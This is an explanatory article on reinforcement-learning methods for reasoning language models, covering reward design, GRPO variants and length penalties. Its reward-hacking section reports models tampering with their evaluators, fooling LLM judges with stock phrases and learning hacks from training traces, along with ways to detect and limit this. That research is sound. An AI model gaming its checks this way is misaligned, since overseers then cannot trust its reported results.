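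DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo. DeepSeek's version split an answer into parts, tried several continuations of each, and used a value model to estimate which were promising. Because text has vastly more possible continuations than a board game has moves, DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each part, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. It also depended on the value model, which was hard to train well enough for the results to keep improving. *DeepSeek-R1* says these failures don't show that either approach is unworkable.

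Later work has mostly tried to get around those objections. PRIME (2025) avoids labelling steps by deriving step scores from outcome labels and the policy's own rollouts. It also reports that a scorer trained once, in advance, became less accurate as the policy changed.

*Back on Track* (2026) applies step rewards to diffusion language models, which write by refining a whole passage over many passes. Each pass is a step, so DeepSeek's first objection does not apply. Removing the rewards from the early passes made the model noticeably worse. Scoring each step by looking 16 passes ahead instead of one raised accuracy by only 1.6% and took 44% more GPU-hours. The results are encouraging for step rewards that need little compute, but they provide little evidence about ordinary reasoning models, whose steps have no natural boundaries.

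Experiments have supported the objection about exploitation. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, a policy trained against a process reward model lost 43% of its reward gain when its responses were rephrased, which means that much of what it had learned was style. In another, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on process reward scores fell from 71.1% to 31.2% on GSM8K. The same researchers avoided this by using the step scorer only when every rollout in a group had failed. An outcome reward provides no training signal in those groups, and the answer checker still set the reward in all the others. Using process rewards in this limited way looks like their most promising role in ordinary reasoning models so far.

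### Tasks with no answer key

Where no reference answer exists, the older solution is the reward model from RLHF, also known as a preference model. It gives each response a score $s$, and in the usual form, the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. For R1, DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order to cancel any bias towards the first or second position. DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner, and balanced the lengths of the winning and losing responses so that the model would not learn to give higher scores just for length. It trained a separate safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or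 unsafe.

A rubric can show what a response did well, which a single score doesn't. It breaks the judgement into criteria, and a language model marks the response on each one. For a request to explain opportunity cost, the criteria might be that the response defines it as the value of the best alternative given up, gives an example, and doesn't confuse it with money already spent.

Rubrics can fail because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the criteria leave out something that matters. Gupta and Joshi describe a medical training run in which, under a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the response had not met grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge removed that trend, but judges working without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4% of prompts, so the policy had become better at satisfying the rubric while getting worse at the task. Fixing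 that requires better criteria, and it helps to write them with a good answer at hand. A model trained with such rubrics scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, compared with 32.0 when the rubrics were written without one.

A generative reward model is a language model that reasons in writing about a response before scoring it. *DeepSeek-V4* replaces preference models with this method for tasks that are hard to verify. The policy itself writes the responses and grades them against rubric-guided data, and reinforcement learning trains both skills together. DeepSeek argues that this lets the judge use all of the model's reasoning ability, so its scores are robust and it needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. A judge that trains alongside the policy also shouldn't fall behind it the way PRIME's fixed scorer did.

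The obvious risk is that a model won't penalise errors it can't recognise. *DeepSeek-V4* gives no figures to support its claim of robustness, and the closest evidence is discouraging. It comes from models trained on their own majority vote, where the reward goes to whichever answer most rollouts agreed on. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi describe one such run in which accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward kept rising. They also find that even a little outside checking prevents most of this damage. DeepSeek's method has some outside checking, from rubrics and human annotations, but DeepSeek hasn't published enough to show whether it is sufficient.

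Labs train the same model on both kinds of task, so it matters whether gains in one carry over to the other. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 5,000 prompts at a time, changing only the prompts and the reward. They gave the reward model no reference answers.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024–2026 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
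|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Answer checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half of each | Checker for mathematics, reward model for chat | 81.0 | 14.1 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |

Training on chat prompts with the reward model improved mathematics and code scores almost as much as training on mathematics with the answer checker did. Training on mathematics also raised conversation scores, but they stayed far below those reached by training on chat prompts. R1's first reinforcement learning stage showed the same limit.

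For the first result, Yin and colleagues capped responses at 3,072 tokens, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's limit. No version scored above 15% on AIME, the hardest test, where the answer checker kept a small lead. Some Qwen models also improve on mathematics tests when the rewards are random, as a later section explains, so gains of this size may come more from the base model than from the reward. The experiment shows that a short run on chat can bring out skills the model already has, but not that a preference model could replace the checker in a long run like R1-Zero's.

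### Reward hacking

A model hacks its reward when it learns to satisfy the checker without doing the task. Some rollouts trigger a false positive by chance, and the update makes similar rollouts more likely, so the trick soon becomes widespread even if the model has no intention to cheat.

Gupta and Joshi describe training Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, on LeetCode programming problems in a set-up that let the model's code overwrite the program that evaluated it. In runs of this kind, the model's first attempts at tampering fail and it goes back to solving problems. Later attempts succeed and the model comes to rely on tampering, most readily when honest solutions seldom earn a reward. Phi-4-mini ended up hacking in 99.9% of its rollouts and solving 1.2% of the problems. The researchers then found a pattern in the model's internal activity that correlated with taking shortcuts, and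 reduced the advantage of rollouts that showed it strongly. Hacking fell to 24.9%, but the share of problems solved rose to only 12.0%.

A policy can hack its reward without access to the evaluator. A language model that compares short answers with a reference can be hacked, although *DeepSeek-R1* suggests it is fairly safe. Later tests found that a single punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase could get a wrong response accepted. Such tricks fooled Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. In one training run against a vulnerable judge, 94% of the policy's outputs became just the words "Thought Process:".

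The usual sign of reward hacking during training is a reward that keeps climbing while an independent measure stalls or falls, as R1's Codeforces score did. Without a second measure, a hacked run's training curve looks like success. Reading samples also helps, because the outputs often get shorter or start to look alike. A single clean run is weak evidence that the reward is sound. With one judge, five of ten otherwise identical runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

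The most basic precaution is to score some rollouts with tests that aren't used to compute the reward. These tests can also show that a flaw in the reward is harmless. In one coding experiment, faulty tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out tests by only 0.2 points, apparently because the model had found no general way to exploit the faulty tests.

Stronger verifiers help less than their accuracy suggests. One that graded answers far better than Math-Verify improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. Fixing the specific weakness that a policy exploits works better. Retraining a judge on the phrases that had fooled it prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets, though a new search found other phrases that fooled it up to 31% of the time. For agents that use tools, tightening the graders cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering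 the success rate. That test used models that were already trained, and Gupta and Joshi found no study that had trained an agent against an imperfect grader to see what it would learn.

Developers can also limit how long they train a model on a flawed reward, as DeepSeek did with R1's preference rewards. Alternatively, they can mix in a trusted checker, but this is expensive. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using a perfect checker on every tenth step meant that training that would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required using the checker on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

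Models can also learn to hack from their training data. In another experiment from the survey, researchers fine-tuned six models on reasoning traces, only 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the models, both from Qwen, began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. The problem disappeared when the researchers filtered the traces by whether the solution worked instead of by the reward it had earned. Any lab that starts from another model's traces, as Olmo 3's developers did, has the same reason to check them.

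## Turning rewards into model updates

After the verifier scores a batch of rollouts, an algorithm uses the scores to update the model's parameters. Most published recipes use GRPO or a variant of it. The variants differ only slightly, but the differences affect how long the model's answers grow and which problems it learns most from.

### From the policy gradient to PPO

All these methods start from the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the average reward fastest. For a question $Q$ and a response $a$ with reward $r$, it is

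$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[(r-b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid Q, a_{<t})\right].$$

$J$ is the average reward, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over sampled responses, $a_t$ is token number $t$, $a_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $b$ is the baseline. The difference $r-b$ is the advantage, so the formula describes the same kind of update as the prime-number example.

The baseline doesn't change the average direction of the update. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof. The probabilities of all possible next tokens always add up to one, so the effects of adding a constant to every reward cancel out on average. But a good baseline reduces noise. For example, one more success on a problem the model nearly always solves shouldn't cause a large update.

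The formula assumes that the current policy generated the responses. Generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, so labs often generate a large batch, split it up and update the model on each part in turn. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses 16 updates per batch. From the second update onwards, the rollouts are off-policy data, because a slightly older version of the model generated them.

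Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm from 2017, keeps track of this with a probability ratio for each token:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid Q, a_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid Q, a_{<t})}.$$

The denominator is the probability that the token had when the model wrote it. PPO then maximises, for each token with advantage $A_t$,

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big),$$

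where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. The usual $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. Suppose a token in a good response started with a probability of 0.50. Once updates have raised it past 0.60, the ratio exceeds 1.2, the clipped term stops growing, and the token has no further effect on the update. If its probability has instead fallen to 0.35, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so training can still bring it back up. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) describes the result as a pessimistic bound, since clipping can remove the incentive for a large change but never adds one.

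PPO gets its advantages from a value model, a second network that estimates at each token how much reward the policy can expect from there. In principle, this estimate could drop at the words "9 is prime", so that the update penalizes the mistaken step. But the value model is usually about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when the only reward arrives after the last token.

### What GRPO removes

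*DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper, introduced GRPO to avoid the value model. The baseline is simply the group's average reward. Lambert counts the saving as one fewer set of model weights in memory, two instead of three. The full objective is

$$J_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|a_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big\}\right].$$

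$G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, $a_i$ is rollout number $i$, $|a_i|$ is its length in tokens and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the ratio for its token $t$. The advantage compares its reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}.$$

Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so GRPO gives up the value model's chance of blaming a particular step.

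The last term, $D_{i,t}$, penalises drift from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The penalty is $x - \log x - 1$, where $x = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. It is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.25, the penalty is 0.19. *DeepSeekMath* uses a $\beta$ of 0.04, which reduces this to 0.008.

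Many later recipes leave this penalty out. Liu and colleagues explain that in RLHF the penalty keeps the policy close to text that the reward model scores accurately, and that a rule-based checker isn't limited to such text. This is only true if the checker also works on unfamiliar answers. *Magistral* (2025), the report on the French company Mistral's first reasoning models, adds that the policy drifts a long way even with the penalty, so running a copy of the old model to calculate it isn't worth the compute.

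### Eight rollouts, two of them correct

Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. The two large positive advantages and six small negative ones sum to zero. The scale of the rewards makes no difference, so the advantages are the same in *DAPO*, which gives wrong answers −1 instead of 0.

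A group whose eight answers are all right or all wrong still teaches the model nothing. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimated how often this happens using 215,608 mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give no signal, and with groups of 64, 17% still would.

DAPO uses dynamic sampling, which discards the uniform groups and keeps sampling problems until every group in the batch contains both right and wrong answers. When DAPO's developers added their changes to GRPO one at a time, dynamic sampling raised AIME 2024 accuracy by eight points, more than any other change. They argue that the extra sampling needn't slow training, because the time per batch depends mostly on the few longest responses. However, it can take a lot of compute; in a simulation by Bay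 and Yearick, dynamic sampling needed 3.5 times as many rollouts.

Like the difficulty filters described earlier, dynamic sampling tends to discard hard problems that the model could learn from. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) raises this objection and varies the number of rollouts from problem to problem. Bay and Yearick's figures show why a fixed number is wasteful. For a problem the model solves half the time, 11 rollouts give an average update 95% as large as a very large group would give, but for one it solves 5% of the time, reaching 95% takes 69 rollouts. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling but increases the advantage of the rare correct answers it finds on hard problems.

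### How length changes the penalty

GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its length, $|a_i|$. In the example, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a push of −0.00058 per token, while one of 10,000 tokens gets −0.000058, a tenth as much. Short correct answers also get a stronger push per token than long ones, but in the positive direction. Training therefore favours shorter answers when the model is right and longer answers when it is wrong.

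Liu and colleagues argue that this bias accounts for some of the growth in response length that people had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning, including in R1-Zero. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH problems with and without the division. Responses grew longer in both runs as the reward rose, so the bias doesn't explain all of the growth. But they kept growing after the reward had nearly levelled off only in the run with the division. Wrong answers on the test sets were much shorter without it. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on right answers alone.

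Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five popular open-source PPO programs they checked, although PPO's formula doesn't include it. They suspect it came from pretraining code, where every sequence has the same length, so dividing by length is harmless.

Their corrected method, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), divides by a constant, such as the maximum response length. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group:

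$$\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{G}|a_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|a_i|}(\ldots).$$

Either way, every token in a group has equal weight, so longer responses have more influence. If seven rollouts have 1,000 tokens each and one has 10,000, the long one gets 59% of the weight under DAPO, compared with 12.5% under GRPO.

### Whether to divide by the standard deviation

Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation, so the advantage is the reward minus the mean. Liu and colleagues object that the division gives extra weight to problems that are very easy or very hard for the model, because rewards on those problems vary least. This table shows the effect for groups of eight. The last two columns use Bay and Yearick's formula for the size of the whole group's update, scaled so that an even split equals 1.

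| Correct out of 8 | Standard deviation | GRPO advantages (right, wrong) | Dr. GRPO advantages (right, wrong) | GRPO update size | Dr. GRPO update size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | +2.65, −0.38 | +0.88, −0.13 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58 | +0.75, −0.25 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.50 | +1.00, −1.00 | +0.50, −0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.33 | +0.38, −2.65 | +0.13, −0.88 | 0.66 | 0.44 |

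*What Broke & Why* says the bias gives very easy and very hard problems larger advantages than evenly split ones, but this is true only for the rarer outcome, such as the one correct answer in eight. An evenly split group still produces the largest overall update. As the split becomes more uneven, the update shrinks less under GRPO than under Dr. GRPO.

Whether that is a flaw depends on the goal. Dr. GRPO follows the gradient of average accuracy, so it gives a rise from 5% to 6% on one problem the same weight as a rise from 50% to 51% on another. GRPO gives the first rise more than twice as much weight as the second, which a lab may want if it cares most about problems at the edge of the model's ability.

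Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, give a different reason for dividing by the standard deviation. When a model solves a problem about half the time, its success rate can bend sharply as the parameters change, and a large step may overshoot. Near 0% or 100%, the curve is flatter and a larger step is safe. Dividing by the standard deviation makes steps smaller in the first case than in the second. Their proof that this speeds up learning uses a much simpler model than a neural network and assumes that each question has exactly one correct response.

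Their experiments agree fairly well with the theory. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, and by step 300 its training accuracy was about 3 points higher with the division than without it on the easier problems, and about 7 points higher on the harder ones. The gap then narrowed. The division also beat a version that used one standard deviation for the whole batch, so the benefit didn't come merely from larger steps. The division made no clear difference for a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems.

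Mistral compromised by dividing by the standard deviation across each small batch, so every problem in the batch is scaled by the same amount. It found no significant difference between the options in its tests. REINFORCE++, as *Part I* (2025) describes it, also subtracts the batch's mean, so a group with eight correct answers can still produce an update. On this evidence, per-problem scaling helps when difficulty varies a lot and matters little otherwise. The case against dividing by length is stronger.

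### Keeping rare tokens in the update

PPO's clipping range is proportional to a token's probability, which is hard on rare tokens. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before it drops out of the update. A token at 0.9 has a nominal limit of 1.08, so the clip never stops it. *DAPO* blames this for a collapse in variety early in training, when the responses to some problems became nearly identical. Its remedy is to set the two limits separately:

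$$J_{\text{DAPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i |a_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|a_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})A_i\big)\right].$$

DAPO sets the upper margin $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ to 0.28 but keeps $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ at 0.2, because a wider lower margin would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero. It still divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, but drops the reference penalty and adds a penalty for overlong answers. In the step-by-step comparison, raising the upper margin added two points on AIME and token-level averaging added one. Differences that small could easily be noise, although the developers say the averaging also made training more stable.

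The new limit lets the rare token's probability reach only 0.0128. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), from the Chinese company MiniMax, reports that this wasn't enough. When its developers trained a model with GRPO, long reasoning failed to develop, and they traced the problem to clipping. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck" often begin a new line of reasoning, but the base model gave them low probabilities. A single update could push them past the limit, and they then had no effect on the rest of the 16 updates on that batch.

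Their algorithm, CISPO, never drops a token. It limits the token's weight instead:

$$J_{\text{CISPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i |a_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|a_i|}\text{sg}\big(\min(\rho_{i,t},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\big)\,A_i\,\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid Q,a_{i,<t})\right].$$

The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", means the program treats the weight as a fixed number. Suppose the token "Wait" appears in a correct rollout and its probability has already risen from 0.01 to 0.015, a ratio of 1.5. GRPO and DAPO would both stop updating on it. With a cap of 1.28, CISPO would keep raising its probability, using a weight of 1.28 instead of 1.5. The cap slightly biases the gradient, but every token still contributes to it.

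MiniMax compared the methods on Qwen2.5-32B, using DAPO's training problems. CISPO matched DAPO's AIME 2024 accuracy in half as many steps. The advantage may be smaller for a lab that makes only one or two updates per batch, because the ratios are less likely to reach the limit. *DeepSeekMath* made just one update per batch, so every ratio was exactly 1 and clipping had no effect.

CISPO also averages over all the tokens in a group, giving each token equal weight. This removes one length problem but caused another when MiniMax raised the maximum response length from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens. Wrong answers grew faster than right ones and reached the limit first, so the ends of long responses received mostly negative updates and turned to gibberish. MiniMax stopped repetitive responses early, tightened the limits on updates and restored some averaging by response.

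### One ratio for the whole response

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) on Alibaba's Qwen team object to the token ratios themselves in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*. They point out that reweighting old samples to represent a new policy works only as an average over many samples, while GRPO has just one sampled token at each position in a response. They therefore consider each token's ratio mostly noise, which builds up over thousands of tokens. They report that this can make a large model collapse, and that returning to an earlier checkpoint and adjusting the settings often doesn't help.

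Their method, GSPO, calculates a single ratio for each response:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(a_i\mid Q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i\mid Q)}\right)^{1/|a_i|}, \qquad J_{\text{GSPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(s_iA_i,\ \text{clip}(s_i,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})A_i\big)\right].$$

The ratio $s_i$ is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so it stays close to 1 and needs very tight limits. Zheng and colleagues used 0.9997 and 1.0004. If one token in a correct 1,000-token response doubles in probability and the rest stay the same, $s_i$ is $2^{1/1000}$, or about 1.0007. That is above the upper limit, so the whole response drops out of the update. In a 10,000-token response, the same change gives about 1.00007, which is within the limits, so the response stays in the update.

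In the GSPO paper's experiment, GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO but reached higher accuracy with the same compute. The model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. After one update, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same text had changed, which made the token ratios fluctuate. Unlike GSPO, GRPO worked on this model only if the program recorded the original choice of experts and reused it, which took extra memory and communication.

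The reason for GSPO's success is less certain than the success itself. Taking the root in $s_i$ departs from the reweighting theory, which calls for the full ratio. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained the same model with GSPO's clipping but without its weights, and the learning curves mostly overlapped with GSPO's, which isn't surprising because the weights are so close to 1. The overlap suggests that GSPO works by leaving out responses that have drifted too far.

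GSPO leaves out whole responses, which is imprecise. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) says that GSPO often needs limits so strict that learning slows down, and *HISPO* (2026) criticises it for treating all parts of a long chain of thought alike. GSPO also keeps both divisions that Dr. GRPO removes, including the one by length.

### Which labs use which method

| Method | Divides the advantage by | Averages over | Limits | Reported use |
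|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Group's standard deviation | Each response, then the group | Each token's ratio | DeepSeek, 2024 to 2026 |
| Dr. GRPO | Nothing | A constant | Each token's ratio | Sea AI Lab's research models, 2025 |
| DAPO | Group's standard deviation | All tokens in the group | Each token's ratio, with a higher upper limit | ByteDance, 2025 |
| Mistral's version of GRPO | Small batch's standard deviation | All tokens in the group | Each token's ratio, with a higher upper limit | Mistral, 2025 |
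| CISPO | Group's standard deviation | All tokens in the group | Each token's weight, without dropping tokens | MiniMax, 2025 |
| GSPO | Group's standard deviation | Each response, then the group | The whole response's ratio | Alibaba's Qwen3 models, 2025 |

Labs combine these changes freely. Mistral, for example, took the higher upper limit and token averaging from DAPO, and adjusted that limit between 1.26 and 1.28 during training to keep responses varied.

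Less information is available about 2026. DeepSeek still names GRPO as the algorithm for DeepSeek-V4's specialists, while Alibaba hasn't said what it used for its latest closed models. Researchers outside the big labs still work with the 2025 methods. *Glasseek* (2026), an October paper on training search agents, builds on GSPO. In November, *What Broke &amp; Why* recommended Dr. GRPO for runs where responses get longer but accuracy doesn't improve.

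The evidence for each method comes mainly from its own developers, who compared it with GRPO on one or two models, though a later section describes a much larger comparison. Their results are most useful for showing which problem each method addresses. GRPO is the simplest and has been used the longest in large models. Dr. GRPO is a sensible choice when wrong answers keep getting longer, and DAPO when responses lose variety or when all the responses in many groups get the same reward. CISPO makes most sense when each batch is used for many updates, and GSPO when a mixture-of-experts model has unstable token ratios.

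## Controlling how long the model reasons

Reinforcement learning usually makes a model's responses longer. Some of the extra text is useful work on hard problems and some is padding, but a reward based only on correct answers doesn't distinguish between them. Developers can penalize length in the reward, set a budget in the prompt, or train separate effort settings, but it is hard to cut the padding without also cutting reasoning the model needs.

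### Why responses grow

Suppose a model has learned to check each sum twice. The second check occasionally catches an error, so responses that include it earn slightly more reward on average, and the reward doesn't penalize the extra tokens. Training therefore makes the second check more common on all problems, including those where the first answer was already right. *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case in which R1 and QwQ-32B wrote more than 10,000 tokens in answer to "What is 2 + 3?", mostly by repeating the same steps. GRPO's division by response length, covered in the previous section, also makes responses longer.

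Reward models have a different flaw. They often give longer responses higher scores. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 against a reward model with ordinary GRPO, and its average response on Arena-Hard grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With their length control added, responses averaged 1,178 tokens and scored slightly higher (92.8 compared with 90.6), so most of the added text was evidently padding.

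In a standard design, the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so doubling a response's length roughly quadruples the computation for these comparisons. DeepSeek redesigned this mechanism for its 2026 models. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, with a million tokens of context, the larger model uses 27% as much computation per token as DeepSeek-V3.2 and 10% as much memory for earlier tokens.

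### When more reasoning stops helping

The most careful study of the best reasoning length is *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, by Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026). They trained three small models with DAPO's recipe, varying only the method and strength of length control for each. This produced families of similar models with different average reasoning lengths. They tested these on four mathematics benchmarks and, for one model, two coding benchmarks.

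In many of these families, accuracy rose with length and then levelled off or fell. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model did best on AIME 2024 with a moderate penalty, scoring 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response. Without a penalty, it used more than 12,000 tokens and scored 19.5%. The pattern was weaker for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which did as well or slightly better with no penalty.

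The longer responses were not simply worse. Nohara and colleagues also looked at the most common answer to each problem, called the mode. It kept getting more accurate as length increased, even where the average single attempt did not. What grew was the share of attempts that disagreed with the mode:

$$\text{mode leakage} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Q}|}\sum_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \left(1 - p_q^{\text{mode}}\right),$$

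where $\mathcal{Q}$ is the set of problems and $p_q^{\text{mode}}$ is the share of attempts at problem $q$ that gave the most common answer. If a model answers 77 in 40% of its attempts at the prime-number problem and gives scattered wrong numbers in the rest, a majority vote will be right but a single attempt will usually be wrong.

The best length therefore depends on how people will use the model. Long reasoning suits users who can run many attempts and take a vote, while a shorter chain may be better for a single answer. The exact peaks probably don't carry over to large models, since the largest model in the study had 4 billion parameters and no response could exceed about 16,000 tokens.

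### Charging for length in the reward

The mildest penalty applies only near the maximum length. *DAPO* adds this term to the reward for a response of length $\ell$:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0, & \ell \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{buffer}} \\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{buffer}}) - \ell}{L_{\text{buffer}}}, & L_{\max} - L_{\text{buffer}} < \ell \le L_{\max} \\[4pt] -1, & \ell > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

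DAPO sets the maximum response length $L_{\max}$ to 20,480 tokens and the buffer to 4,096, so the length penalty starts at 16,384 tokens. A correct response of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the buffer, so it earns 0.5 instead of 1. Adding the penalty raised AIME 2024 accuracy from 38% to 41%.

A lower token limit during training does more harm. In a test by Li, Lou and colleagues, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 41.0% on AIME 2024 after ordinary GRPO, 34.8% after training with an 8,000-token limit and 32.5% with a 4,000-token limit. Scores on the easier MATH-500 barely changed. A fixed limit reduces performance most on hard problems because they take more tokens to solve.

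Moonshot AI instead compared each response with others for the same problem. *Kimi k1.5* (2025) gives a correct answer the length score

$$0.5 - \frac{\ell - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}},$$

where $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. A wrong answer gets the same score or zero, whichever is lower, so it can't earn a bonus for being short.

| Length in tokens | Length score if correct | Length score if wrong |
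|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 8,000 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The program multiplies this score by a weight and adds it to the reward for correctness. Moonshot found that the penalty could slow learning early in training, so it left the penalty out at first and added it later. It also used the penalty in a separate final phase, with a much lower maximum length, to shorten the reasoning of a model that already worked well.

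This kind of penalty can cause problems with GRPO, which divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. If all three responses in the table are correct, they differ only in length, and the division gives advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22 however small the penalty's weight is. If all three are wrong, the advantages are +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41, so the two shorter wrong answers become more likely even though neither received a bonus. Li, Lou and colleagues tried Moonshot's penalty with GRPO and training collapsed. They blame the added term, which lets a model gain reward for shorter answers without solving anything. Moonshot used a different update rule that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its runs would have been less exposed to this problem.

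### Multiplying instead of adding

The method that Li, Lou and colleagues propose is group relative reward rescaling, or GR³. It multiplies the original reward $R$ by a factor that shrinks with length:

$$\hat{R} = R \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}.$$

Here $\bar{\ell}$ is the group's average length and $\alpha$ is the strength of the length penalty, which was 0.33 in their main runs. A correct answer gets a reward of 0.75 at average length, 0.86 at half that length and 0.60 at twice that length. A wrong answer gets zero at any length.

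Training can still discourage long correct answers. If 15 of 16 responses are correct, the average reward is about 0.70. A correct answer twice the usual length earns less than that, so it becomes less likely. To limit this, a short calibration at the start of training looks for the largest $\alpha$ that almost never gives a correct answer of average length a negative advantage. The program also drops groups in which every answer is correct, since those would teach the model only to be brief.

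The main comparison started from the 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1:

| Training | AIME 2024 | Tokens | AIME 2025 | Tokens | MATH-500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 52.4 | 13,213 | 39.4 | 14,032 | 92.1 | 3,994 |
| GRPO | 57.1 | 11,079 | 44.7 | 12,540 | 92.1 | 5,006 |
| GR³ | 60.1 | 7,923 | 46.9 | 8,582 | 94.0 | 1,764 |

GR³ used about 30% fewer tokens than GRPO on the AIME problems and 65% fewer on MATH-500. Its accuracy leads of two or three points are small for such short tests, and on LiveCodeBench it scored slightly lower than GRPO (41.6% against 42.4%) with about a third fewer tokens. These results suggest that GR³ removed a lot of text with little or no loss of accuracy, which fits the finding of a larger study, discussed in the next section, that length penalties mainly affect efficiency.

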